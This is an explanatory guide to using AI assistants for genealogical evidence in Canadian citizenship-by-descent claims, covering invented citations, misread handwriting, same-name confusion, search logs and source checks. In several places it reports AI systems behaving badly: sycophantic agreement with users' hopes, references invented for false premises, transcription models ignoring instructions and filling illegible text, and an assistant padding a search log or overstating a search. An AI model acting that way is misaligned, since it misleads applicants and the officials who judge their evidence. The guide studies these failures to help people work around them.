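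In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 15%, both giving a lack of reliable details as the reason. Each of the other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention across all responses, at 10%, but 21% of the references it did give were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered, invented 13%. So an assistant that often declines is not necessarily more reliable when it does answer, though the comparison is rough because the models did not all face the same mix of passages.

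These percentages do not carry over to parish registers, so genealogy needs its own test. A medical paper has a unique title, and other papers may cite it many times, so a model is far more likely to have learned its details than those of one baptism. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that models invent more on subjects with sparse training data. However, the medical test demanded a complete reference with an identifier, and models might abstain more often in an ordinary conversation.

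People still cite older figures. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 made up 18% when writing short literature reviews on 42 topics. The models could choose papers they knew, so GPT-4's 18% does not show that models have since become worse. American Ancestors repeats rates of 33% and 48% for two OpenAI models and takes them to mean that users got wrong information more than a quarter of the time. Those rates come from an early 2025 test of factual questions about people, and they should not guide expectations of current assistants.

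Progress has not been steady, though. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer models from three Chinese developers, again without search, and found that the 2026 models cited far more sources. The number of invented references per response rose in every comparison, even where the share of citations that were fake did not. The paper speculates that developers now train models to search and cite, and that the models keep citing when they have no search tool. If so, an assistant with search turned off may cite less reliably than its abilities would suggest.

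### What search changes

According to the Red Cross notice, these systems do no research, which is true of a model without search. The notice also claims that they cannot report when information is absent. This is true of most models in the medical test but not Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half the time. Even when a model declines, Ellen learns only about the model's limits and still doesn't know what is in the archive.

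An assistant with search can do some research by querying a catalogue, reading the results and reporting when a query finds nothing. It still cannot report that no record exists. This is largely true of an archivist too, but the two differ in how much they can see. Web search mostly reaches open pages that are already in text form, so it can miss catalogues behind a login and cannot read register images that nobody has transcribed. Some archives now offer their own assistants, which answer only from the documents the archive has digitized. If such an assistant finds no baptism for James, the register may not have been digitized.

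Search does not end invention either. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave as sources. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. (A real page can also be missing from the Wayback Machine, and genealogical pages behind a login often will be.)

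Two of the ten were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary search models. Google's agent accounted for most of these, inventing 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. A report is therefore no more trustworthy for being long and having a hundred links. Most of the models compared are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

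Rao and colleagues also found a partial fix. They gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works and let them correct their own answers. Confirmed dead links fell to less than 1% of citations for all three. But a weaker model with the same tool kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. The tool also only checks that a page exists.

How much search helps overall is unclear. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced false statements, but note that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid citations at rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models, and online search had no consistent effect. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) suggests this may be partly because a model connected to a database still has to copy the details from the results, and can make errors in doing so. An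 assistant could find the right register in a catalogue and still give Ellen the wrong volume number.

Misreporting a source is the error that search is least likely to remove, and the best-known evidence comes from law. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put a representative set of questions to legal research tools from Westlaw and Lexis, which look up real cases before they answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) reports that the tools gave false or unsupported answers at rates between 17% and 33%. They misstated what courts had decided, or presented an argument as a court's ruling when the court had rejected it. An assistant would make a similar mistake by citing James's death certificate as official proof of his birthplace, when the certificate only repeats what his son said.

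Those tools have changed since 2024, so the percentages are out of date. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit knew of no more recent independent figures for them. It noted that newer models invent fewer cases but that inaccurate accounts of real ones remain common. The later studies above mostly count whether a source exists, because a program can check that. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires a person to read it, and Topaz and colleagues, for instance, did not assess this.

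An assistant's search results also reflect mistakes in the material it searches. American Ancestors gives the example of a Harvard College record in which automatic transcription on the website FamilySearch turned the name into "Harman Collens". A search for "Harvard" would miss that record, however careful the assistant was.

### Two people with one name

Measurements of how often assistants confuse people with the same name in old records are hard to find. Merging two people's identities may be the most dangerous of the four failures for a citizenship or lineage claim, because the documents themselves are genuine.

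An assistant can merge several people's records into one life without inventing anything. A search for James Doyle in New Brunswick in the 1880s may return a baptism, a census entry and a marriage that belong to two or three men. Because the assistant has to write a coherent answer and the name is the most obvious link between the results, it may treat them as records of one man. If the summary leaves out conflicting details, such as a different mother or a sibling born four months earlier, the reader has no reason to suspect a second man.

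The tests include some related errors. Topaz and colleagues describe a model that gave the exact title of a real study of heart disease and fat tissue with the identifier of a real paper on orthodontics. That model was working from memory, though. An assistant that can open the records has information it could use to tell people apart, but the tests don't show how often it would do so.

### Misread handwriting

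The best models now read clear English handwriting very well. The historian Mark Humphries and a colleague tested several on 50 letters, minutes, legal papers and journals from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, about 10,000 words in all. Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 1.7% of characters wrong, or 0.7% not counting punctuation and capital letters, and added no invented text. Claude Opus 4.5 got 4.3% of characters wrong and OpenAI's model 16.8%. Humphries used Google's developer service with particular settings and warns that the ordinary Gemini app behaves very differently.

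Church registers are harder. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested models on 453 images in 29 languages. The rates below are the share of characters a model got wrong, including text it skipped or put in the wrong order.

| Handwritten collection | Images | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pages in English | 20 | 4.3% | 3.6% | 12.9% |
| French parish and civil records, 1600–1800 | 10 | 10.2% | 13.0% | 36.9% |
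| Parish marriage records from Spain, 17th century | 10 | 20.6% | 18.5% | 15.2% |
| German administrative records, 1470–1805 | 10 | 56.3% | 48.8% | 72.8% |

The samples are tiny and all three models are about a year old, but the differences between the rows are large enough to matter. An assistant that reads James's 1891 census page well may do badly on a French register from the 1700s, the kind of record many people with Quebec ancestors need.

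Newer models still misread unfamiliar material. Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 two solved pages as examples and tested it on handwritten registers from Bangladesh. A person would have had to change 10% to 12% of the characters in its drafts. On 200 index pages, it got the record number wrong 49 times, and 37 of those errors involved a single misread digit. A much smaller model, trained on tens of thousands of pages from the same kind of register, left 2% to 4% of characters to change. Training on the type of record seems to matter more than general ability.

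For a citizenship claim, the kind of error matters more than the rate. A model that reads handwriting combines how well each possible word fits the marks on the page with how likely that word is in ordinary text. Suppose the priest wrote "Doyel", and the marks fit "Doyel" twice as well as "Doyle". If "Doyle" is fifty times more common in the model's training text, the model favors "Doyle" by 25 to 1. Models do not literally do this calculation, but their errors look as if they did. Older software that relied more on letter shapes might have produced "D0ycl", which is easier to notice as an error.

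Generative History found that in 61% of Gemini's mistakes, the model had replaced what was on the page with something more probable, usually a modern spelling or standard punctuation. Names and numbers made up only 6% of the errors, perhaps one every few pages. But applicants need these details, and a model can rarely work out a name or a year from context. The team behind *Lighthouse* (2026), an assistant for civil rights archives, preferred missing information to false information. It kept its flawed older transcripts because model-made ones, though they read well, were less reliable on the names of people and places.

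Different models can also misread a word in the same way. In a follow-up, Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcription with those of two other models. Gemini had made 139 errors, not counting punctuation and capitals, and all three models had the same wrong reading in 33 of them. In some of those 33, the models had corrected the writer's spelling, such as "Mooss" to "Moose", and three were errors in dates or numbers. If two assistants both read James's surname as "Doyle", both may still be wrong.

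Worse errors turn up on damaged pages. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested open models, which anyone can run on their own computers, on 175 mostly typewritten pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The best model got fewer than 2% of characters wrong on a typical page. Yet some models added people to lists of names, or replaced one person's name with another's where the typing was legible. They also filled unreadable patches with plausible words, although the researchers had told them to mark these as illegible. Different models filled the same patch with different words, which suggests that the words did not come from the page.

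Humphries saw nothing like this in Gemini's transcriptions, but the two results are compatible because he used stronger models and better images of English text. Ellen can't be sure which result applies to her records, because a microfilmed parish register may have clean pages next to ruined ones.

### When the user hopes for an ancestor

Ellen is likely to ask something like "Where was my great-grandfather James baptized in Chatham?" The question assumes that he was baptized, that it happened in Chatham and that a record survives. Models also tend to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was partly to blame. Users may give a thumbs-up to an answer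 that finds their ancestor even when the ancestor is invented.

There is fairly good evidence that assistants go along with false assumptions. Topaz and colleagues removed a reference from each of 69 passages. In 50 of them, the removed reference was itself invented, so there was no genuine original to restore. Most models supplied a reference anyway, usually a different invention from the one in print. Google's AI did something similar when the British judges asked it about "Horleston", a case that does not exist.

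Neither example proves sycophancy, since the models may have been guessing, as they do on other questions. The judges got an answer even though they were not hoping for one. To measure the effect of hope, a researcher would have to ask about the same missing baptism both neutrally and as an eager descendant, and compare how often the assistant invents an entry. The researcher could also present two real James Doyles, one born in New Brunswick and one in Ireland, and see whether the assistant picks the Canadian more often when the user mentions a citizenship application.

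## Searching for records and reporting what was not found

When Ellen asks where James was baptized, the assistant can plan a search instead of answering from memory. It should first check the authority's current requirements, which for Ellen are in the document list on canada.ca. Then it should list the facts that still lack proof. For Ellen, the only one is James's birth in New Brunswick.

The assistant can then name the kinds of record that might prove this birth and the institutions likely to hold them. New Brunswick began registering births across the province in 1888, several years after James was born. But some people registered a birth decades later, for instance to prove their age for a pension, and the Provincial Archives of New Brunswick keeps late registrations. A church may have recorded his baptism. Library and Archives Canada has the census pages, and James's marriage record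 in Massachusetts may give his birthplace.

An assistant with web access can run some of these searches itself, but the important ones usually require writing to an archive, and archives are overloaded. CIC News' *Archives overwhelmed after Canada opens up citizenship to millions of Americans* (2026) reported in May that the New Brunswick archives might need six to eight weeks just to respond to a first inquiry. Prince Edward Island's archives, where requests had risen 143%, had stopped predicting when orders would be ready. Archives across Canada have since described growing backlogs, according to the Association of Canadian Archivists' *Bill C-3 and Archives* (2026).

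A vague email could therefore delay Ellen by two months. A good one includes James's name with its likely misspellings, his parents' names, the place, a range of dates and the type of record. Ellen should also ask the archivist which registers and years the search covered, since she will need those details if the archivist finds nothing. She should not ask whether she qualifies for citizenship. IRCC has told archivists that determining eligibility is not their role and that they should send such questions to its web form.

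The assistant should record every attempt in a search log, a dated list of where someone looked, how, and with what result. It is best to do this during the search, since the same search may give different results later, as the junior solicitor in *Murray* found.

### What an assistant can say before it sees the page

An assistant may well have learned which archive should hold a parish register for particular years, because many guides for family historians describe how institutions keep their records. If it names the wrong archive, the staff there will probably say so. But general knowledge of parish registers can't support a claim that a baptism is on page 41, because that depends on what is written in one particular book.

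There are also steps in between, which an assistant can easily blur:

| What the assistant says | What it must have seen first |
|---|---|
| "Catholic baptisms from Chatham in the 1880s should be with the parish, the diocese or the provincial archives." | Nothing, as long as the wording makes clear that this is an expectation |
| "The archives' catalogue lists a Chatham baptismal register for these years." | The catalogue entry |
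| "An index lists a James Doyle, baptized in 1881, and gives page 41." | The index entry |
| "The baptism is on page 41, and the priest named the parents as Thomas and Margaret." | An image of the page, or the page itself |

If the assistant has only seen the index, it should say so, since indexes contain copying errors. Ellen can still use the entry to tell the archive where to look.

### Canada's recall of certificates

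On Saturday, June 13, 2026, IRCC told some people who had received citizenship certificates under Bill C-3 to surrender them. The Canadian Press' *Confusion spreads as Ottawa defends orders to surrender citizenship certificates* (2026) reports that in every letter its reporters saw, IRCC said the recipient had either failed to provide documents from original sources or had not given a written explanation of why they were missing, with evidence of attempts to get them. Recipients could send more evidence, but IRCC also told people whose citizenship was under review to return their Canadian passports within 15 days.

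One of the recipients was Bridget Burnett, a health psychologist in Colorado. She had sold her house, bought another in British Columbia and booked movers for June 24. Her mother and son also got letters. Burnett had sent IRCC a certified 1861 census record from Library and Archives Canada, showing that her great-grandfather was a British subject in Canada. She had also sent an email from the New Brunswick archives saying it had no copy of his birth certificate. IRCC had told her in December 2025 that a support unit would review the application more thoroughly, and it issued the certificates in February.

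So Burnett's file contained a document from an original authority and proof that she had looked for a better one. The press reports don't mention whether she also explained the gap in writing, and IRCC may have flagged the file because she didn't. On June 20, a week after the first letters, IRCC emailed all three family members that their citizenship was valid. Burnett told The Canadian Press (*Ottawa reverses order to surrender some 'lost Canadian' citizenship certificates*, 2026) that the department had never asked her for more documents. The staff she reached by phone could not tell her why it had flagged the file. Immigration.ca reports that several other people also got their certificates back without sending anything new.

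Applicants had reason to be confused. IRCC adopted the "original authority" wording only on June 17, four days after the letters went out. Lisa Middlemiss, an immigration lawyer in Montreal, said officials had previously told lawyers they preferred certified copies but would consider any supporting evidence.

IRCC explained on June 30 that a routine review had found 100 certificates with "potentially insufficient supporting documentation", and that unclear guidance from the department may have been to blame, according to The Canadian Press' *Immigration department blames ‘unclear’ guidance for citizenship document recalls* (2026). IRCC had restored 33 of the certificates, was still working on the other 67, and had finished reviewing about 6,500 others.

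It is unclear what the 6,500 were. The Canadian Press calls them certificates, while *IRCC claims only 1% of citizenship by descent applicants impacted* (Moosapeta and Rodrigues, 2026) calls them applications. IRCC described the 67 as about 1% of all certificates issued under the new law, which would fit a total of roughly 6,500 certificates. But a week earlier, a spokesperson had said the department was reviewing about 4,100 claims.

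IRCC said it would restore the remaining 67 certificates or contact their holders within days. They were still unresolved on July 7, according to *What IRCC’s surrender letters revealed, and what applicants can do going forward* (Rodrigues and Moosapeta, 2026). The department does not appear to have published a final result.

The dispute over the recall was about where documents came from and how applicants had explained the gaps. Neither IRCC nor the press reported AI as a cause, and nobody has suggested that the records were fake. An accurate copy of a real baptismal record can be rejected because it came from a genealogy website. If an assistant finds James on such a site, it should treat the entry as a lead and tell Ellen which office to ask for the record. Burnett's experience also suggests that an applicant with a careful file can still run into problems. Since IRCC reviewed certificates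 it had already issued, Ellen should keep her log and correspondence after hers arrives.

### How to document an absence

Before June 2026, IRCC already asked for written explanations of certain gaps, but Moosapeta says the general demand for proof that applicants tried to get a missing document is new.

The most formal proof is a no-record letter, a statement from an archive or registry that it searched and found nothing. Ellen probably doesn't need one. The Association of Canadian Archivists' *Bill C-3* (2026) reports that IRCC told archivists at a meeting in the summer of 2026 that an email from the archive is enough, as is documentation of a search of "the responsible authority's records". Moosapeta cautions that this came up in the question period and is not in the slides. But on canada.ca, IRCC itself gives emails with original authorities as an example of proof, so Ellen can rely on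 the answer about emails.

The words "responsible authority's records" mean that someone searching with an assistant can't use a screenshot of an empty Ancestry result in place of a reply from the archive that keeps the register, or a documented search of the archive's own records. The screenshot shows only that Ancestry's index returned nothing.

The reliability of a no-record letter also depends on the information in the request. IRCC will search its citizenship records for a person for $75, or for free with a certificate application. IRCC's *Guide for Paper Applications for a Search of Citizenship Records (CIT 0058)* says that it sends a letter stating there is no record even when staff couldn't locate one from the information provided. A misspelled surname could therefore lead to an official letter stating that there is no record when one exists. Applicants should keep a copy of their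 request.

This search would not help Ellen anyway. James was born in Canada and had no need to naturalize there, so a search for his naturalization should find nothing even if the family story is true. For the same reason, he should not appear in the Canada Gazette's lists of naturalized people, which Library and Archives Canada offers as a free database for 1915 to 1951. An assistant could add both searches to the log and make Ellen's file look more thorough, but the officer would learn nothing from them about James's birth.

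Sometimes the record never existed. CIC News suggests that an applicant can then include an archive's published policy confirming that nobody issued birth certificates in that period. The assistant may know from general reading that New Brunswick started issuing them in 1888, but Ellen should attach the archive's own page as evidence of the date.

This explains why the best document is missing but does not prove that James was born in Canada, so other records have to fill the gap. Besides the substitutes on IRCC's list, CIC News mentions delayed birth certificates that a relative filed decades later, and the marriage certificates of an ancestor's children, which may give the parents' birthplace. It warns that such records support the main chain of documents but do not replace it.

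### Ellen's search log

A bad search might leave Ellen with this note:

> Searched Ancestry for James Doyle. No birth record found.

The note covers one website and one spelling, and it gives neither the date of the search nor the years searched. A reader can't tell from it whether the site has any registers from Chatham, or whether the search would have found "Doyel". An assistant could make the note worse by rewriting it as "After an extensive search, no record of James's birth exists."

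Here is a better log. Like Ellen, the log and the replies in it are invented, and they don't describe what these bodies really hold. A real log would also give the collections' reference numbers. This one omits them because someone could go looking for an invented number.

| Date (2026) | Where, and who searched | What the search covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 8 | FamilySearch index of baptisms; assistant | Doyle, Doyel, Doyal, Doil; Northumberland County, 1879–1884 | One James Doyle, baptized in 1881, twenty miles from Chatham. His mother's name does not match the death certificate. Not used. |
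| Sept. 9 | Library and Archives Canada, 1891 census; Ellen | Every page for Chatham | James, 9, born in New Brunswick, with parents Thomas and Margaret. Saved the page from the archive's website. |
| Sept. 10, reply Oct. 29 | Provincial Archives of New Brunswick; archivist | Births and late registrations, same spellings, 1879–1884 | Nothing found. The email names the records searched. |
| Sept. 14, reply Oct. 5 | Catholic parish in Chatham; parish secretary | Baptisms, January 1881 to December 1882, page by page | Nothing found. Pages for August to October 1881 are missing. |
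| Oct. 6, reply Oct. 30 | Massachusetts State Archives; staff | Marriage of James Doyle, 1900–1912 | Found, 1907. Birthplace Chatham, N.B.; parents Thomas and Margaret. Copy received. |
| Oct. 6, reply Nov. 12 | Diocesan archive; archivist | Second copy of the missing baptism pages | It has none. |

The searches cover more years than the death certificate suggests because ages in old records are often wrong. The first entry stays in the log although Ellen didn't use it, so that neither she nor the assistant later mistakes the same baptism for a new find. Matching a record to the right person takes more than comparing one name. The parish entry mentions the three months of missing pages because "nothing found" would suggest that the parish did not baptize James in those two years, when it may have.

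The log also names who did each search. The assistant should enter only the searches it ran, with the spellings and years it used, and leave Ellen to enter the others.

IRCC told the archivists that documents do not need to be certified, though an officer with doubts may ask for a certified copy later. Clear color copies should be enough for now.

### Ellen's explanation

Rodrigues and Moosapeta expect a vague letter about a missing document to fail, and a letter that sets out each step to carry real weight. They write for a law firm's news site, which has an interest in making applications sound difficult, but their advice matches what canada.ca asks for. With the log in hand, the assistant can draft something like this:

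> I cannot provide a birth certificate for my great-grandfather, James Doyle, who was born near Chatham, New Brunswick, in 1881 or 1882. The province began registering births in 1888 (archive's web page attached). On September 10, 2026, I asked the Provincial Archives of New Brunswick to look for a birth record or late registration. It replied on October 29 that it had found none (email attached). The Catholic parish in Chatham searched its baptisms for 1881 and 1882 and did not find James, but the pages for August to October 1881 are missing (email attached). The diocesan archive has no other copy of those pages (email attached). I am sending three other records of his birthplace. The 1891 census lists James, age 9, as born in New Brunswick. His 1907 marriage record gives Chatham, and his 1951 death certificate gives New Brunswick. My search log is attached.

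Every statement about the search matches an entry in the log. The letter says that people looked for the record and did not find it. It doesn't claim that no record exists, because Ellen can't prove that. It also doesn't claim that James's baptism must have been on the missing pages. That is possible, but Ellen doesn't know that his parents had him baptized in Chatham. Officers give no weight to speculation, and one who noticed the guess might read the rest of the letter less generously.

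### Military files lost in the 1973 fire

Some US veterans' service files are missing because they burned in the fire at the National Personnel Records Center in St. Louis on July 12, 1973. The National Archives, which now runs the center, estimates that the fire destroyed 16 to 18 million files. It destroyed about 80% of the files of Army personnel discharged between November 1, 1912 and January 1, 1960. It also destroyed about 75% of the files of Air Force personnel discharged between September 25, 1947 and January 1, 1964 whose names come after "Hubbard, James E." in the alphabet.

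An assistant can use these figures to estimate how likely it is that a file burned, but they can't confirm whether a particular file did. Suppose a man left the Army in 1958 and now wants compensation for a back injury from a truck accident in Germany. His file probably burned, but about one in five files in his group survived. The center had no duplicates or index of the files, so it has no complete list of what it lost, and he has to request his file to find out. If he had served in the Navy, or in the Air Force under the name Adams, the fire would be unlikely to explain a missing file, and the assistant should suggest looking elsewhere.

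When a file is gone, the center tries to reconstruct the veteran's service from records kept elsewhere, such as pay vouchers, hospital admission records and the daily reports in which Army units noted who was sick or absent. To search these, the staff need to know his unit, roughly when he was hurt and where he was treated. The assistant should ask the veteran what he remembers before it suggests anything. If it suggests a likely unit or month and he agrees, the staff may search the wrong reports, and the guess may end up in his sworn statement as a memory.

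VA accepts a wide range of evidence in place of lost medical records. The veteran can send statements from people who served with him or medics who treated him, police or accident reports, and letters or photographs from his time in service. Records from civilian doctors and pharmacies can also help, as can examinations for a job or an insurance policy soon after discharge. A letter home from 1957 that mentions the crash and two weeks in an Army hospital could be very useful, because someone wrote it at the time with no claim in mind, and the center can use it to decide which hospital and month to search.

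The veteran has more help than Ellen because US law requires VA to make reasonable efforts to find evidence for his claim. VA must keep looking for federal records until it concludes that they don't exist or that further searching would be futile. If it gives up, it must tell him which records it could not get and how it tried to find them. He should keep that notice with his own log, because the notice may show a hospital or period that nobody has searched.

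The veteran still needs some evidence of the accident and of its link to his back trouble, because the fire does not prove the injury, just as the missing parish pages do not prove James's baptism.

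## Checking each source before it is used

An index entry isn't enough to accept a record, and often it isn't enough to reject one. Ellen's assistant found an index entry for a James Doyle baptized in 1881, twenty miles from Chatham. The baptism is in her log, but she left it out of her file because the mother's name did not match. That was hasty, because nobody had looked at the register. If the priest shortened Margaret to "Margt", a volunteer typing up the index could easily have read it as "Mary".

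Every record that might go into the application needs five checks:

| Check | When the record passes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It exists at the cited place | Someone has found the entry at that reference, in the holding body's own images or on its shelves | The assistant, if the images are online; otherwise an archivist |
| 2. Someone has seen it | The user or the assistant has an image of the page, or the user has a certified copy | The assistant can read an image; the user has to order one that isn't online |
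| 3. It supports the claim | A word-for-word copy, compared with the image, contains each fact that the application takes from it | The assistant drafts the copy and the user compares it; an archivist can help with hard words |
| 4. It concerns the right person | Several details besides the name fit, and other people with that name do not | The assistant lists and compares candidates; the user decides |
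| 5. The authority accepts its form | The copy comes from the right body, in the right format, with any translation the rules require | The assistant reads the current rules; the user orders the copy; a translator vouches for the translation |

The early checks usually take the least time and money, so little is wasted if a bad citation fails there. Ellen should still read the rules on what form the copy must take before she orders anything, because one copy from the right archive can prove that the record exists, let her read it and satisfy the authority.

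In its *Guiding Principles for Responsible AI in Genealogy* (2025), the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy expects people to verify AI output against other records. The US National Genealogical Society has adopted the principles in full, but the one-page document does not explain how to do this verification.

### Confirming that the record exists

An assistant with web access can open an archive's catalogue and see whether the archive holds a register for the cited parish and years. If the catalogue describes a volume of 180 pages, a citation to page 212 is wrong. The record is not verified until someone has looked at the cited page.

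When a search finds nothing, the assistant should not say the record was invented. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of scientific references, used a main index that did not yet include some real papers, so it sent doubtful cases to a second model with web search. Reviewers agreed with the resulting verdicts 93% of the time. Parish registers are much harder to find online than scientific papers, so a failed search for one is weaker evidence that the record was invented.

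If the page number came from an assistant's memory, Ellen should mention in her request that an AI supplied it. The archivist can then search for James by name and ignore the number if it is wrong.

### Why the same model can't confirm its own citation

The barrister in the *Y (China)* appeal checked with ChatGPT and was misled a second time. If a model never learned which page James is on, asking it again won't supply the page number. It may repeat its first answer, which looks like confirmation, or give a different one, which at least shows the user that something is wrong.

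Models are also poor at noticing their own mistakes, even when they have the knowledge to correct them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own answers but corrected the same errors when they were presented as someone else's. Its measure of this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore moves the review to a fresh conversation, where the model receives the work as outside material. This may help with faulty reasoning (many of the errors in the earlier study were mathematical), but it can't supply a fact about a register that the model has never seen.

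Search helps much more. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models could sort 792 physics references into correct, slightly wrong and invented. The models were right 56% to 70% of the time from memory and 74% to 82% with web search. The researchers' own system, which first finds the closest real paper and then has a model compare the two, reached 89%. It caught nearly all the invented papers but had more trouble with real papers with an altered year or author, the equivalent of a real archival register cited with the wrong page number. Khajavi and colleagues expect their system to do worse in fields with weak indexes, which surely include church archives.

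A model can also reject a genuine source. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, gave several models 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts, and GPT-5.2 called 1,379 of them fake. On another set, GPT-5.2 rejected no genuine references, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 94% of them. Both models are about a year old, but such inconsistent results are a reason not to discard a record just because a model calls it fake. Shi and colleagues also found that chat systems did not reliably run a search even when told to, so Ellen should ask for the address of the page the assistant opened and open it herself.

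### Getting the image

The image should show the whole page, not just the line with the entry. In many registers the year appears only at the top, and a note in the margin may record a later marriage or correct a name. The entries above and below show how the priest formed his letters.

A certified copy is sometimes a stamped photograph of the page and sometimes a form that a clerk has filled in from the register. The North Carolina Department of Administration's *Genealogical Methodology Guide* (2018) classes official record copies as derivatives, but treats them as the best evidence when the original is not available. An officer will normally trust the form, but the clerk may have misread the handwriting in the register, so if a name on the form looks wrong, Ellen should also ask for an image of the page.

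### Copying the words before interpreting them

Suppose Ellen writes to the parish twenty miles away and gets a photograph of the entry, which is in Latin. (The entry, like the rest of her case, is invented.) A literal transcription would look like this:

> Die 14 Augusti 1881 baptizavi Jacobum, natum die 2 hujus mensis, filium Thomae Doyel et Mar[iae?] Kelly.

A translation goes underneath it, on a separate line:

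> On August 14, 1881, I baptized James, born on the 2nd of this month, son of Thomas Doyel and Mar[y?] Kelly.

An assistant that skipped the first step might report that the register shows "James Doyle, born August 2, 1881, to Thomas and Margaret Doyle". That sentence corrects the surname, drops Kelly (presumably the mother's maiden name), and replaces a doubtful first name with the one Ellen was hoping for. She could not notice these changes without going back to the image.

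Archives teach human volunteers the literal method for the same reason. The Millar Project's *How to transcribe an 18thC manuscript letter*, from the University of Edinburgh, tells people to keep the writer's spelling, mark uncertain and illegible passages, and turn off the spelling checker. Northumberland Archives' *Handy Hints Guide for Transcribing Documents* warns that some programs change the spelling without the typist realizing it. Language models do this too, and no setting reliably prevents it.

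Transcription marks are not fully standard. The State Archives of North Carolina put square brackets around letters that the transcriber adds to expand an abbreviation, as in "p[er]son", when the word is certain. The University of New Brunswick's libraries use square brackets for guesses and curly brackets for missing text. Chatsworth's *Tudor wage book transcription guidelines at a glance* avoids this confusion by adding a question mark when the supplied letters are uncertain. An assistant can follow any of these conventions, as long as it explains its marks at the top of the transcription.

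Dates need the same care as names. In old French registers, "7bre" means September, whose name comes from the Latin for seven. An assistant that reads it as "July" will date a birth two months too early. It should keep "7bre" in the literal copy and write "September" in the translation.

It is probably safer to ask for the transcription before telling the assistant who the record is supposed to be about. If it has already been told that James's mother was Margaret, it is likely to transcribe "Mar" followed by a smudge as "Margaret".

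Then Ellen compares the copy with the image, checking names, dates, ages and relationships letter by letter. She doesn't need Latin for this. She can't leave the check to a second model, because it may make the same mistake as the first. For the mother's name, she can look at how the priest wrote Maria and Margarita elsewhere on the page, or ask the parish for a sharper image. If the word is still doubtful, she keeps the brackets around it.

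Here the sharper picture settles it. The word is "Mariae", so the mother was Mary.

### Who may translate

An assistant's translation is good enough for Ellen to decide whether a record is worth pursuing, but not for the application. IRCC accepts a translation without an affidavit if the translator is certified and in good standing with a Canadian provincial or territorial body. Any other translator must be fluent in both languages and swear to that fluency and the translation's accuracy before a notary or, within Canada, a commissioner of oaths. The applicant and the applicant's relatives, including first cousins, may not translate the documents. A cousin in Quebec who reads French can help Ellen understand the family's registers, but someone else has to translate them for the application.

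The US rule for immigration applications is looser. eCFR's *Submission and adjudication of benefit requests* requires a full English translation, which the translator certifies as complete and accurate, and a statement that the translator is competent. It doesn't mention relatives or require a professional qualification. Under either rule a person has to vouch for the translation, so a translator could start from an assistant's draft but would still have to check every word against the record. US officials may also ask for the native form of a name if a document uses an anglicized one, which is another reason to keep "Jacobum" in the transcription.

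### Which James Doyle?

The boy in this register has the right name, roughly the right age and a father called Thomas. A simple calculation shows how strongly such matches suggest that he is Ellen's great-grandfather.

Suppose five men in a parish are called James Doyle, one of them is the right one, and before Ellen looks at any details each is equally likely to be him. She picks one and finds that his age fits. The right man is certain to fit. Each wrong man has a 20% chance of fitting by luck, which is about what she would expect if she accepts any of three birth years and the men's births are spread over fifteen. On average, 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 wrong men will fit, so the chance that she has found the right one is:

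1 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 56%

Now she finds that his father's name fits too. If a wrong man has a 10% chance of having a father called Thomas, the expected number of wrong men who fit on both points is 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability rises to:

1 / (1 + 0.08) ≈ 93%

The result depends heavily on how many men share the name. An assistant that searches a whole province has many more candidates than a priest who knew his own parish. The table is based on an assumed 10% chance that a wrong man's mother also matches.

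| Men with the name | Age fits | Age and father fit | Age and both parents fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 93% | 99% |
| 40 | 11% | 56% | 93% |

A match on age and father that looks convincing within one parish has only about an even chance of being right if the assistant found it by searching among forty men.

The calculation also treats age and father's name as independent, but men who share a name in a small place are often related, and families reuse names. If a wrong James has a 40% chance of having a father called Thomas, the 93% falls to 76%. Instead of guessing this chance, the assistant can estimate it by counting how many fathers in the local census are called Thomas.

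The right man may also fail to match, if someone recorded his age wrongly. And he may not be in the register at all.

Ellen can do much better by checking all five men instead of stopping at the first who fits. Suppose the right man's recorded age fits 90% of the time. If she checks one man and he fits, there is about a 53% chance that he is the right one. If she checks all five and only he fits, the chance is 90%, although she has learned nothing new about him. These figures assume that James is among the five. In the original version, where the right man always fits, a lone match would be certain if James were known to be in the register, but a 30% chance that he is missing lowers the figure to 70%. An assistant is well suited to comparing many entries, which people find tedious. It should show Ellen which candidates it rejected and why.

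One mismatch can outweigh several matches. Ellen has found a boy in the Latin register who has a 93% probability of being the right one, but his mother's first name is different from the one she expected. Suppose the right man's baptism would give a different first name for his mother only 5% of the time, while a wrong man's would do so 90% of the time. The probability then drops to about 41%, which is too low for Ellen to use the record but high enough to keep it as a possibility.

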